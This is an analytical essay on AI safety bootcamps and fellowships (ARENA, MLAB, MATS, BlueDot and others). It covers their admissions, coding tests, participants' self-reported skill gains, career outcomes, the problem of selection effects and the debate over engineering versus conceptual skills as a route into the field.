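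In its reports on both 2026 runs, ARENA gave a more general reason for revising the course: leading methods can become obsolete "within a matter of months". It hoped to hire someone in 2026 to develop material full-time. But the speed of the field doesn't explain every gap. In 2023 the organisers wanted to cover how to supervise AI on hard tasks, and participants were still asking for this in 2026. What ARENA teaches also depends on who has time to write good exercises, and McDougall, who wrote most of the 2026 additions, works on interpretability at Google DeepMind.

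### What has stayed the same

Much of the course is the same as in 2023. Before they arrive, participants do exercises on PyTorch, linear algebra and einops, a library for rearranging the dimensions of tensors. They start the course with PyTorch, image-recognition networks and backpropagation, then build GPT-2, look for induction heads and implement PPO. They work mostly in pairs and finish with a project of about a week.

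ARENA used the Bob-and-Alice replication as the sample exercise in its call for applicants in both 2023 and 2026. It also kept a line listing "using GPT-3 and 4 to streamline your learning" among the topics for the first week.

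## Who gets in, what they learn and where they go

ARENA turns away most applicants. It received 571 applications for its eighth run, about 200 more than for the seventh, and 27 people started the course. It gives two figures for the number accepted, reporting 30 offers in one place and 35 people selected in another. The second figure fits the attendance better, since eight of the people selected couldn't come.

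| Run | Applications | Selected | Share selected | Took part | Had or were doing a doctorate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 | About 330 or 350 | 33 | 9–10% | 28 | 11 |
| 6.0 | About 280 | 31 | 11% | 27 | 7 |
| 7.0 | About 370 | 34, plus 4 from earlier rounds | 9% | 29 | 7 |
| 8.0 | 571 | 30 or 35 | 5–6% | 27, of whom 26 finished | 12 |

ARENA first reported about 350 applications for its fifth run and later put the number at about 330. BlueDot was far less selective in 2022, when it offered places on its reading course to 342 of 450 applicants, or 76%.

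### Form, coding test and interview

Selection for ARENA's eighth run took seven weeks. Applicants filled in a form by 8 March 2026 and took a coding test between 19 March and 5 April. The organisers held interviews the following week and announced decisions on 15 April. ARENA kept the same three steps for the ninth run and expected the form to take no more than 90 minutes.

Besides programming skill, the organisers look for signs that an applicant will work on AI safety rather than on AI in general, because the course teaches skills useful for both. They also advertise narrowly, on the 80,000 Hours job board, in AI safety channels and through their own mailing list, so many applicants already know the field.

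Redwood used similar steps. Buck and Nadeau asked MLAB applicants to fill in a form, take online tests and talk to a staff member. In *Resources for the Redwood Research Triplebyte Test*, one applicant, a web developer, asked for advice on the required coding test from Triplebyte, a company that assessed programmers for employers. Redwood used Triplebyte's tests again for REMIX, but Nadeau and colleagues also wanted "rigorous curiosity", a drive to consider every way a model might be doing something and to narrow the possibilities by experiment. The programming standard could vary with an applicant's background in mathematics or empirical science.

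### What a coding test can detect

ARENA called its test for the sixth and seventh runs "Leetcode-style", after a website of short programming puzzles. A typical puzzle is to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. Checking every pair works for a short list, but a list of a million numbers has about 500 billion pairs. A better program goes through the list once, storing each number and checking whether it adds up to the target with one already stored. If the list is 8, 3, 11, 6 and the target is 9, the program finds the answer when it reaches 6, because 3 is already stored.

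Someone who solves the puzzle quickly can probably write correct code without much help, which ARENA's exercises require. But the puzzle doesn't test whether they can prove Sperner's lemma, notice when the average used in an ablation still contains the information it should remove, or judge which question about a model is worth a month's work. A good logician who has never learned Python would fail it. An interviewer can ask about mathematics or about arguments for and against a research plan, but ARENA lists no separate test of either.

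Some supervisors test research ability more directly. One asks applicants to spend about 12 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice and write up what they learned. About 32 of them then spend five paid weeks trying research online, and the supervisor chooses about eight. This process is much closer to the job than a puzzle is, but the application takes a lot of unpaid time, and most applicants won't get a place.

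The best data on whether coding tests work come from MATS, a mentored fellowship that analysed five rounds of its own admissions (MATS, 2026). In the latest round, about 2,200 people applied, and a language model screened them and scored their materials. Mentors ranked the roughly 600 who reached them, and MATS made about 120 offers. For the empirical track, technical execution made up 35% of the score, and mathematics made up 20% of that, or 7% of the total. Interpretability mentors gave mathematics more weight in their own rankings.

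MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' scores on a commercial coding test with admission decisions and mentors' later ratings of their work. In three successive rounds, a randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one about 71%, 70% and 78% of the time. Yet among the people admitted, scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings, with correlations of −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02.

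MATS concluded that it should drop the test or give it less weight. The result is weaker evidence against the test than it looks, because mentors rated only the people MATS had admitted. Huber, Cohen and Staub call this problem compensatory selection. Suppose a fellow's performance is the sum of a coding score and a research score. Four people get in, with coding scores of 10, 8, 6 and 4 and research scores of 2, 4, 6 and 8, respectively. All four perform at 12, so the coding score doesn't predict who does best among them. But each point of coding skill still raises performance by one, and an applicant with 4 for coding and 2 for research would have performed at only 6.

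In all three rounds, fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower ratings for their alignment with MATS's mission. This fits the explanation, since we would expect the same pattern if MATS admitted some less committed people for their coding skill. The data are also consistent with the coding test measuring little of what research requires.

The rest of the application didn't predict the ratings well either. According to MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, all the information combined explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in the same three rounds. Even these figures are probably too high. MATS used at least seven pieces of information, and in a group of 55 people, the size of the last sample, seven useless ones would explain about 13% of the variation by chance. The ratings also mostly record a general impression. Mentors scored fellows on four qualities,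 but a fellow who did well on one usually did well on all.

Commitment to safety is harder to test than programming. MATS asked applicants to rank several risks from AI and scored how closely their answers matched a reference ranking. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15.1% of applicants who scored in the top fifth on this question and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. How many kinds of safety activity applicants had taken part in made almost no difference. The ranking question may measure agreement with the field's usual views as much as commitment, so it could count against a thoughtful applicant who disagrees. MATS also checked it against mentors' choices rather than against who was still working on safety years later.

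### Participants' ratings of their own skills

ARENA surveys participants just before the course and again on the last day. They rate their skills from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert). They also estimate how long it would have taken them to learn the material alone. The table gives the averages, including those ARENA reported for the sixth run.

| | 5.0 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
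| Participants | 28 | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| PyTorch | 5.0 to 7.4 | 5.1 to 7.1 | 4.9 to 7.4 | 4.3 to 7.0 |
| Interpretability | 3.4 to 6.1 | 3.7 to 6.1 | 3.7 to 7.0 | 3.7 to 6.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.2 to 6.4 | 3.2 to 5.8 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 3.0 to 6.0 |
| Evals | 3.9 to 7.5 | 4.2 to 7.0 | 4.5 to 7.9 | 3.7 to 7.3 |
| Estimated weeks of self-study | 9.3 | 10.8 | 9.4 | 9.6 |

The gains are large and similar from run to run. Participants gained more confidence in specific tasks than in whole subjects. In the eighth run, the average confidence rating rose from 3.0 to 6.0 for reinforcement learning and from 3.3 to 7.9 for building a DQN agent. That makes sense, because someone who has just built a DQN knows they can do it, but has also discovered how much else there is to learn.

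ARENA's participants estimated that the course material would have taken them 9.6 weeks of self-study. ARENA compares this with a five-week course, but the estimates for the four taught weeks add up to 9.6, so four weeks is the fairer comparison. By these estimates, the course more than doubled the participants' speed. The saving was greatest in reinforcement learning, where one week of teaching replaced 3.3 weeks of self-study, and smallest in evals, where it replaced 1.3. One participant thought the speed mattered less than the structure and motivation, without which they might not have studied the material.

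Interpretability was the most popular part of the course in both the seventh and eighth runs, but by a much smaller margin in the eighth. In the seventh run, 15 of 29 participants chose it as their favourite part, 5 chose reinforcement learning, 4 evals, 4 the final project and 1 the fundamentals. In the eighth, 9 of 26 chose interpretability, 8 reinforcement learning, 5 the fundamentals, 3 the project and 1 evals. Even so, participants' confidence in evals rose by 3.6 points in the eighth run, more than in any other taught subject. Overall enjoyment was 9.7 out of 10 in the seventh run and 8.8 in the eighth, when around ten people criticised the morning lectures, mostly for going too fast.

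Another problem with self-ratings, which ARENA itself raised after the sixth run, is that people discover how little they knew as they learn a subject. Someone might rate themselves 5 at the start, realise later that 3 would have been right, and finish at 7. The survey then records a gain of 2 instead of 4. Self-ratings can also overstate the gain if people are in a generous mood on the last day of a course they enjoyed.

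For the seventh and eighth runs, ARENA asked participants to judge in hindsight how accurate their first self-ratings had been. In the seventh, roughly equal numbers thought their ratings had been too high, too low and about right. In the eighth, most thought they had been about right, a sizeable minority thought they had been too low, and two people thought they had been too high. The question is useful, but the answers are also self-ratings.

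Comparing the starting scores of different groups is also risky. The eighth group came through the toughest selection and included the most doctoral students, yet it began with lower ratings in PyTorch, reinforcement learning and evals than the seventh. ARENA attributes this to doctoral students from outside AI safety being especially aware of what they didn't know, in which case a low score can reflect good judgement about one's own skills.

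None of these surveys included a comparison group. ARENA chose motivated people who could already program, and many of them would have learned something about transformers in those five weeks anyway. The self-study estimates are meant to account for this, but participants had to guess how they would have done studying on their own.

In *ARENA 2.0*, ARENA's organisers said they wanted to assess the exercises without relying on self-report, and to judge final projects on depth of understanding, originality, teamwork, clarity and code quality. The reports on runs 5.0 to 8.0 still rely mainly on the two surveys. A simple improvement would be to give everyone an hour to repair a broken transformer before the course and an hour to repair a different one afterwards. If half the group got the two models in the opposite order, a difference in difficulty between them wouldn't distort the result.

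### Jobs before and after

MLAB worked partly as a long job interview. Redwood hired three of the 28 participants in the first run and three of the teaching assistants, and made an offer to a fourth participant, who took a job outside alignment instead. About two-thirds of the participants were students who couldn't start work immediately. If the four offers went to the nine or so people who could, Redwood tried to hire nearly half of them. That is a high rate, but the staff had chosen these people and then watched them program for three weeks. The offers show that MLAB was a good way to find employees, but they are weaker evidence of how much it improved them.

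At the end of ARENA's eighth run, six participants had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, and all six had received their offers before the course began. Another six were in at least one hiring process, and two of those processes had come about because the participants were at ARENA and its shared office. These were the only two cases in which the course had clearly helped someone towards a job by the last day, and neither had yet led to one. Eight more participants were applying for jobs in the field, five planned to, and one intended to work on the overlap between AI safety and biosecurity.

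Earlier runs look similar. ARENA reported that four of the 33 people in the fourth run had full-time safety roles at the end, and 24 were applying or planned to. After the fifth run, eight people had confirmed offers for jobs or doctoral study, but most already had them when they arrived and came to prepare for the work. After the sixth, four had full-time offers, one had found a part-time job through ARENA, and at least two were in hiring processes that had started because of the course. After the seventh, four people were in hiring processes, one because of ARENA.

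These counts stop on the last day of a five-week course, which is too early to judge participants' careers. Many participants are students, and others go on to a fellowship before they look for work. In 2023 the organisers planned to ask everyone after about six months whether ARENA had helped them get hired and whether they used what they had learned. They already knew that OpenAI had hired one participant for an evals team and that another had reached the final round at DeepMind. The call for the ninth run lists some of the organisations where alumni work but gives no numbers.

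In early 2024, BlueDot used LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and a survey to find out what everyone it had offered a place on its 2022 alignment course was doing. Of these 342 people, 18 (5%) had been working on AI safety when BlueDot accepted them. Two years later, 123 (36%) were doing so roughly full-time.

Of the 105 who had entered the field, 85 had already said in their applications that they wanted to work in it. BlueDot thought the course had helped them find good roles sooner. It judged that most of the other 20, who had planned a different career or hadn't made plans, would not be in the field without the course. That effect is much smaller than the jump from 5% to 36% suggests, though it could still be good value. At £440 a student, the course cost about £150,000, or £7,500 for each of the 20. The estimate depends on what people wrote in 2022 and what they remembered in 2024.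 The field was growing quickly in between, so some of the 20 might have entered it without the course.

Fellowships report much higher rates. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reported that 78% of the MATS alumni who answered a survey were working on alignment or control, or doing independent alignment research. Only 72 people answered, or 46% of those from the first four programmes. The true share could be anywhere from about 36%, if none of the others were doing such work, to about 90%, if all of them were. It is probably below 78%, because people with good news are more likely to reply.

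Some MATS fellows stay for an extra phase of research. Five months after the spring 2024 extension, MATS found that 61% of those who stayed worked full-time on AI safety and another 22% did some safety-related work. LASR Labs says 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. It looks for people who want to join a technical safety team within a year, so many of its fellows must be close to a job when they start.

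Of the 123 alumni who responded to a 2025 MATS survey, 32 said better research or technical skills had helped them, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skills were the most common single answer, but the other three, which are ways of getting noticed and trusted by employers, came up 75 times in total. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond. ARENA participants gave a similar mix of answers when asked for the most valuable thing they had gained. Those in the sixth run mentioned personal connections 14 times, confidence 13 times and technical skills 11 times. In the eighth run, skills came first, with 18 mentions to 12 for connections.

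### How selection can look like teaching

Suppose a bootcamp accepts the 30 of its 500 applicants who are most likely to find a job in AI safety. If 18 of them would have found one anyway and the course makes no difference, the organisers can still truthfully report that 60% of their alumni work in the field. If only 20% of the rejected applicants end up there, the course will seem to have tripled people's chances.

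The programmes select people for qualities that also lead to safety jobs, such as programming skill, knowledge of the field and a wish to work in it. Some ARENA participants already work in the field when they apply. The others would not have been idle without a programme. When MATS asked fellows in 2023 what they might have done instead, 50% said independent research, 46% independent study and 41% a job at a technology company (they could give more than one answer).

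Being selected may help participants even if the teaching doesn't. An employer may treat a place at ARENA as evidence that someone can code, since ARENA has tested them. That helps the participant, but if they are hired over someone equally good who missed out on a place, the field gains little.

### Comparing people on either side of the line

A better test would compare applicants just above the admission cutoff with those just below it. The organisers would rank all applicants, admit those above the cutoff as usual, and later find out what these two groups went on to do. The last person admitted and the first person rejected are probably almost equally good, so if those just above the cutoff are much more likely to be working in safety two years later, the programme probably caused most of the difference.

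Suppose 30% of the people just below the line find safety jobs, and the organisers want to be able to detect an increase to 50%. The usual formula gives the number of people needed in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7) / (0.5 − 0.3)² ≈ 90

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. If ARENA can find ten people per run on each side of the cutoff who are close enough to compare, it needs nine runs, which would take more than three years at its recent pace. Detecting a smaller effect, such as an increase from 30% to 40%, would take far longer because it needs about 350 people in each group.

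Some people decline their places, and leaving them out could make the two groups differ, because those who decline may have better offers elsewhere. The organisers should therefore compare everyone offered a place with everyone who wasn't. In the eighth run, 27 of the 35 people selected attended. At that rate, an increase of 20 percentage points among those who attend becomes about 15 points among everyone offered a place, and the number of people needed in each group rises from 90 to about 150.

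The people just above the line are also slightly stronger than those just below it, and the gap widens as the organisers compare more people on each side. Drawing lots would solve this. For example, the organisers could admit the 20 strongest applicants as usual and choose ten of the next 20 at random. *Difficulties in evaluating the predictive validity of selection tests*, from the exam board Cambridge Assessment, argues for a random sample but describes it as unlikely that a selective university would ever replace its admissions procedure with a lottery. A lottery for a few borderline places would be a much smaller change, especially when interviewers can hardly tell those applicants apart.

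Either version measures the benefit only for borderline applicants, who may gain more or less than the strongest ones. Some rejected applicants will work through ARENA's free exercises or join another programme, so the comparison would show what ARENA adds beyond those alternatives, which is what a funder needs to know.

Course organisers could find out what happened to the applicants they rejected. BlueDot traced its students largely through public profiles, and it could have looked up the 108 people it turned down in 2022 the same way. Application forms could ask for permission to follow up. Organisers could also pay both students and rejected applicants to do the same debugging task, which would measure skill separately from career success.

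Researchers in other fields have done parts of this. In *Validity Of Admissions Measures in Predicting Performance Outcomes*, Kulatunga-Moruzi and Norman compared people McMaster University in Canada had accepted with people it hadn't, because the usual studies can't show how rejected applicants would have done. But they were testing whether the admissions measures worked, not how much the teaching added.

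The closest attempt in the communities that feed these courses, by Yale University's effective altruism group, Yale EA, has the same aim. The group looked for a link between interview scores for its introductory fellowship and people's later engagement. It found none in two years of data, but it had measured only the people it admitted. It then admitted everyone it interviewed to check the scores across the full range. This can show whether interviewers choose people well, but not what the fellowship achieves, because nobody was left out for comparison.

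ARENA's reports, BlueDot's count and the MATS surveys all follow only people who got in. MATS is large enough to be the first to compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. The most promising way is to compare people on its waiting list with the lowest-ranked people who received offers. MATS put about 63 people on the list in the latest round, and two such rounds might supply enough for the comparison. The earlier cutoff, which determined the 600 or so applicants who reached the mentors, is less useful because mentors almost never ranked the people just above it, so hardly any of them became fellows.

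## How the exercises became a common standard for newcomers

People ARENA rejects can still do its exercises alone or on one of several courses that have borrowed them. Adapting a tested curriculum is much easier than writing one, and organisers in other cities began adapting existing material soon after MLAB.

### Copies and adaptations

The Oxford version of MLAB stayed closest to the original. It had room for about ten people and two or three teaching assistants. The organisers mainly shortened the course, though they also added reading groups. By 2025, another two-week bootcamp in Oxford was using some of ARENA's material.

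ML for Good changed more because it teaches beginners. Its exercises follow the familiar order, from tensors and optimisers to transformers, induction heads and reinforcement learning, and several come in a normal and a hard version. Participants write A2C instead of PPO. A2C is a simpler method that also compares each score with a prediction but has no clipping. Participants also learn to attack an image-recognition network, using the gradient for the input. Backpropagation produced this gradient in MLAB's one-weight example, but the optimiser did not use it. With w = 2, x = 3 and a target of 5, raising x to 3.1 raises the prediction from 6 to 6.2 and the squared error from 1 to 1.44. Tiny changes of this kind to every pixel of a photograph can make a network mislabel it. ML for Good's largest addition is its workshops on strategy, governance and conceptual questions.

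The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) ran a part-time version of ARENA in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025, for people who couldn't leave a job, a degree or a family to spend weeks overseas. With ARENA's permission, the organisers taught roughly one ARENA day each Saturday for eleven weeks, then gave participants three weeks for a project. The whole of ARENA would have taken 25 weeks at that pace, so they left out reinforcement learning. They made the cut only to save time, but it meant that transformers and interpretability filled five of the eight weeks not spent on the fundamentals or the project, or 63%, compared with a third at ARENA. Several participants said they missed the reinforcement learning.

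TARA, which teaches ARENA's curriculum, accepted 21 of 46 applicants based on their written applications, and 19 finished. Each participant paid a deposit of 150 Australian dollars and got 165 back for finishing. The programme cost only about 900 dollars a person, partly because volunteers ran it in free rooms. On average, participants put their chance of finishing the curriculum alone at 42%, so for many of them the Saturday sessions and the partner mattered as much as the exercises, which were free. Some complained that their partner's level was too different from their own. The organisers are considering selecting participants for later rounds with a coding test, as ARENA does.

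Student groups have mostly taken up the topics without the programming. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group with no work between meetings, though students can learn about transformers and backpropagation at their own pace. A week on interpretability and evals covers attribution graphs and linear probes, both of which ARENA added in 2026, and the last week includes the "empirical research workflow". The group may not have taken any of this from ARENA, since both follow the same research. Still, a student who takes both courses will study the same methods twice and probably won't encounter Löb's theorem.

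Career guides also recommend these exercises. In an early guide, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda pointed beginners to McDougall's tutorials on TransformerLens and induction heads, subjects that ARENA still teaches. In *How to be an AI safety research engineer*, a BlueDot employee calls ARENA's curriculum the "gold standard" and suggests working through it while living on a student loan. The writer advises readers to decide first which problems they want to solve, because the skills they need depend on that choice.

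### What fellowships and employers ask for

If the courses had defined what counts as alignment skill, we would expect fellowships and employers to ask for ARENA by name, or for something very like its syllabus. At least one research group does. For a project stream on singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how networks learn, MATS tells applicants interested in the empirical side to have engineering experience "at least at the level of a program like ARENA". Applicants for the theoretical side instead need research experience in a field such as mathematics or theoretical physics.

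The other notices are less specific. MATS calls its empirical track, which is its largest, the most common entry point into technical safety research. Applicants need strong Python, the ability to run experiments on models, and the judgement to choose experiments worth running. They take one or two standard assessments of what MATS calls research taste and technical implementation. MATS uses BlueDot's courses as its standard for knowledge of the field. LASR Labs wants machine-learning engineering experience and strong quantitative skills, but doesn't ask for ARENA.

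Employers' requirements vary more. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit in San Francisco, lists PyTorch as an example of the tools applicants should know in its *Research Engineer* advertisement, and describes people with mainly theoretical backgrounds as "generally not a strong fit". FAR.AI, another safety research organisation, requires software or machine-learning experience for its *Research Engineer* post but lists PyTorch as only preferable. For its *Senior Research Engineer* post, it requires fluent Python and accepts experience of training transformers as one of several specialisms.

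In *I'm an experienced SWE*, BlueDot tells graduates of its technical course that good software engineers can contribute without deep knowledge of machine learning. For instance, they can take an experiment that works on 1,000 examples and run it efficiently on millions. ARENA's chapter on training at scale was the closest preparation for this work, but ARENA dropped it after 2023.

Theorists can find jobs too. The Alignment Research Center's *Researcher (expression of interest)* offers full-time posts and visits of one to three months, with most salaries between $150,000 and $400,000. The Center expects to keep a third to a half of its visitors. It wants applicants to its MATS stream to have a strong mathematical background.

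These job notices suggest that ARENA has become a convenient measure of a skill that some research groups would want anyway. Employers would probably list PyTorch even if no bootcamp taught it, because it is a standard tool for experiments on neural networks. There are too few notices to show how common each requirement is.

### What safety teams told MATS

In early 2024 MATS interviewed 31 people, including researchers, organisation leaders and funders, about the staff safety teams needed. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (MATS, 2024) divided researchers into three types. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to plan the next. Connectors link theory to experiment and come up with new research directions. Amplifiers understand the research but are best at managing people and projects.

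| Type of organisation | Most wanted | Next | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers | A backlog of experiments |
| Research groups with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers | The founder usually supplies the research direction |
| Research groups with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators | More people and projects to manage |
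| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors | Funders preferred proposals in a few established directions |

Few groups wanted another Connector, although most would have made an exception for someone with a strong record. One interviewee said many people had big ideas, but they weren't very good ideas. Universities valued Connectors more, especially those who could relate transformers to older work on AI. MATS concluded that the field was attracting too many inexperienced people who hoped to become Connectors.

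Late in 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. Technical teams still preferred Iterators and still saw a need for bootcamp-style training. But they also described gaps that a few weeks of exercises do little to fill, such as navigating a large existing codebase and choosing a research question without constant guidance.

Organisations mainly lacked senior people to supervise newcomers, so they hired people who needed little help, and trusted a recommendation from a researcher they knew more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Participants can't easily earn such a recommendation at ARENA, because they do only a week or so of their own research there. A mentored fellowship can lead to one, so ARENA is probably more useful as preparation for a fellowship than as a direct route to a job.

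### The order of events

Safety laboratories wanted engineers before the bootcamps existed. In *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021), Andy Jones of Anthropic argued that GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2 that OpenAI released in 2020, had suddenly given AI safety an empirical side. Some of the problems people feared in future systems might already be present in GPT-3, where researchers could study them and test solutions. The experiments needed codebases of hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines, and few people in the field had learned to work on software that large. Anthropic was short of engineers, and Jones had heard the same from several other safety groups.

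He suggested that would-be applicants ask themselves whether they could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in it. Someone who could do this for PyTorch could probably do it for Anthropic's own code. He also asked people what they thought about AI and the future, and wanted a nuanced answer. His post appeared in November 2021, the same month Redwood advertised the first MLAB and before ARENA existed, so the bootcamps can't explain why Anthropic wanted people who could work on PyTorch.

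GPT-3 can't be the whole explanation either, because MIRI had begun looking for engineers in 2017. By the end of 2020, though, it had largely given up on the projects it wanted them for. When MLAB opened, newcomers no longer had MIRI's summer programme as a mathematical alternative. This must have made the bootcamps look even more like the natural way in, but Andy Jones's explanation leaves it out.

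Funding helps to explain why the courses lasted and spread, but the evidence about it mostly dates from after they began, so it explains little about why they started. ARENA thanks Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also supports MATS, for supporting its eighth run. Ryan Kidd of MATS paid for the first TARA. In 2024, MATS recorded that funders preferred established directions, which would also have steered independent researchers towards work that already had supervisors and methods.

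Most likely, language models made experiments possible, laboratories then looked for people to run them, and the bootcamps trained some of those people. The courses had more influence over which experiments newcomers wanted to do. A shortage of engineers doesn't explain why so many of the exercises were about interpretability, and ARENA's organisers suspected that the supply of teaching material drew people to the subject.

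### The dispute over engineering as the entry skill

People who favour starting with engineering cite its fast feedback. A beginner who writes a patching experiment knows within minutes whether it runs, and often within a day whether their prediction was right. Someone trying to define when an agent can trust its successor may work for a year without learning whether the definition is useful. Engineers also become useful to other people sooner. According to MATS, even inexperienced Iterators can help a team with many experiments to run, while Connectors often take a long time to produce anything that matters.

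An experiment can work perfectly and still have no bearing on whether a much more capable system would be safe. John Wentworth (2024) makes this complaint about most of the field in *The Field of AI Alignment*. He imagines two new researchers. One works on eliciting latent knowledge, correctly decides after a few months that she is making no progress, and leaves for governance. The other works on debate, produces small but visible results, and keeps his funding. Wentworth thinks this second researcher hasn't helped with any problem that is likely to decide whether humanity survives.

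Even a mild version of this selection has large effects. Suppose 50 people start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones. Each year, 10% of those on hard problems get results, compared with 60% of those on easy ones, and funders renew only the people who do. After one year, 5 people remain on the hard problems and 30 on the easy ones. After two years, we would expect one or none on the hard problems and 18 on the easy ones, even though nobody judged the easy problems more important. Wentworth grants that the easy problems might be the right ones to work on, but argues that the process would favour them either way.

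He also thinks newcomers turn away from hard problems by reflex. In the guarded diamond example, someone might ask how to train an honest system without relying on the cameras, see no way to begin, and go back to an easier version of the problem. In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022), Wentworth had already advised people to look for the hard parts first, because avoiding them could waste several years.

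He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, who in his experience do see ways to begin, and giving them a community largely separate from the present field. He mainly blames recruitment through university effective altruism groups, rather than the bootcamps in particular, because it brought in science students without enough background.

Wentworth says he assumes his main premise, that most researchers work on the wrong problems. A hostile reviewer on LessWrong replied that much of what Wentworth criticises is a sensible preference for problems people can solve, and that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. A friendlier reviewer found the idea of flinching insightful, but thought that people with good research taste could do great work by following their curiosity, without aiming at the whole problem.

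ARENA's eighth group, which included many doctoral students and people with expertise in fields such as particle physics, was quite unlike the students Wentworth describes. But stronger recruits wouldn't remove the selection effect, because a physicist who spends five weeks on ARENA's exercises still learns methods that produce quick results and needs something to show the next funder.

A third position is that teams need several kinds of researcher, so no single entry skill can suit every newcomer. MATS found that most small research groups exist because one Connector had an idea and needed others to help pursue it. A group of Iterators without a Connector would have nothing new to test. Abram Demski's MATS stream on agent foundations has a quite different standard from the bootcamps. MATS describes an applicant's fit for it as roughly proportional to philosophical skill times mathematical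 skill, and doesn't include programming. If we score both skills out of ten, someone with 9 for philosophy and 1 for mathematics gets 9, while someone with 5 for each gets 25.

On the podcast Into AI Safety, Kidd argued that finding more Amplifiers would bring the easiest gains. MATS may be inclined to think so, since it describes its own staff as mostly Amplifiers. A more serious problem is that the field may need Connectors but not offer them jobs, which would make training to become one risky for newcomers. The types also overlap. MATS counts Shlegeris and Christiano as Connectors, and notes that most Connectors know how to design and run experiments.

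Engineering is therefore a sensible first skill for most people who want a technical safety job within a year or two. But using it as the only test of who should enter the field would exclude people whom Demski or the Alignment Research Center might want.

### Hand-written code and coding agents

Coding agents have weakened the practical argument for engineering since Andy Jones made it. Some teams at leading AI companies told Teichman that their work had "completely changed" in three years, and teams were moving towards agents that build whole features on their own. Organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments. MATS hasn't checked how well its interviewees' 2024 views held up, so it is hard to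 know how far to trust these forecasts.

For now, agents seem to help experienced engineers most. Teichman reports that senior engineers notice and correct an agent's bad designs, while junior engineers often accept the code and build on it until someone has to rewrite it. This makes understanding code more valuable, which is awkward for bootcamps because they last a few weeks and the people who understand code best have years of practice.

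Companies can automate some of the checking. Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), says that production code written by Claude should meet a higher standard than code written by a person. Anthropic's precautions include many tests, automated reviews, and fuzzers (programs that feed software unusual inputs to make it fail).

Such checks help less with research code, where a serious mistake may not cause any failure. Suppose an agent trains a probe to tell true sentences from false ones. The dataset contains 200 statements, each worded in five ways, for a total of 1,000 sentences. The agent trains the probe on a random 80% of the sentences and tests it on the rest. The chance that none of a test sentence's four other versions is in the training set is about 0.2⁴ = 0.0016, so almost every test sentence has a near-copy there. The program runs without errors,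 and the probe might score 95% by remembering statements instead of detecting truth. To fix this, the researcher has to keep all five versions of each statement on the same side of the split.

Someone could spot this mistake without having written an attention head by hand. Writing one may still help people understand what their experiments measure, and ARENA's participants found it worthwhile. In the eighth run, their average confidence in building a one-layer transformer rose from 6.6 to 9.2 out of 10. One participant felt they had learned months' worth of material in the few hours they spent building GPT-2. But this feedback doesn't show that participants got better at catching an agent's errors. ARENA could test this by planting mistakes in agent-written experiments and comparing people who did the exercises by hand with people who used an assistant.

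Studying alone may also be getting easier. Participants in ARENA's sixth run estimated that the material on transformers and interpretability would have taken them 3.5 weeks to learn alone. The estimate fell to 3.2 weeks in the seventh run and 2.4 in the eighth. Better language models may be one reason, but some participants in the eighth run fell well short of finishing the material, so they may have estimated the time for less work.

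Selection doesn't yet reflect how people now program. The BlueDot employee who recommends ARENA's curriculum complains that applicants to ARENA and MATS often have to pass coding interviews without a language model, although people use one all the time in practice. MATS asks for strong Python "with and without AI coding tools". There is good reason to keep some unaided tests, because many more applicants could now produce a working fix for PyTorch with an agent's help, and an employer would therefore learn less about an applicant from the fix.

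Training is changing too, though unevenly. LASR Labs now gives its fellows guidance on automating research and presents this as a reason to choose its programme. Agentic coding workflows (ways of giving work to coding agents and checking the results) were among the topics that participants in ARENA's eighth run requested most often, but the outline for the ninth run lists no session on them.

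## Mathematical and conceptual programmes since 2022

MIRI had stopped running workshops by 2022, but newcomers who preferred mathematical or conceptual work to coding soon had other programmes to join. Most were fellowships for people who could already do research. Iliad, an organisation for applied mathematics in alignment, started a full-time taught course in April 2026.

### Fellowships first, then courses

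In the summer of 2022, PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) brought 20 researchers from other fields together with 14 alignment mentors for 12 weeks. The fellows included philosophers, physicists, neuroscientists, biologists and economists. The organisers thought people who study intelligent behaviour in brains, ecosystems or markets might know things that AI researchers don't. The organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt, but the fellowship has kept the old name.

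Conjecture, an AI safety company, ran a programme called Refine from August to October 2022. In Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), the organisers complained that mentors steered newcomers towards a few existing research directions. Refine offered a little teaching and a lot of feedback on participants' own ideas. It closed after one cohort. Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* says this was partly because doing it properly would take more effort and MATS was already doing a great job of expanding conceptual research. In the comments on that post, a reader asked whether anyone had statistics on how many conceptual researchers such programmes produced, and the organiser knew of none.

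John Wentworth used the summer 2022 round of MATS to try out his ideas about how to produce strong researchers, which he described in *MATS Models*. One participant wrote up the exercises in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* so that others could do them alone.

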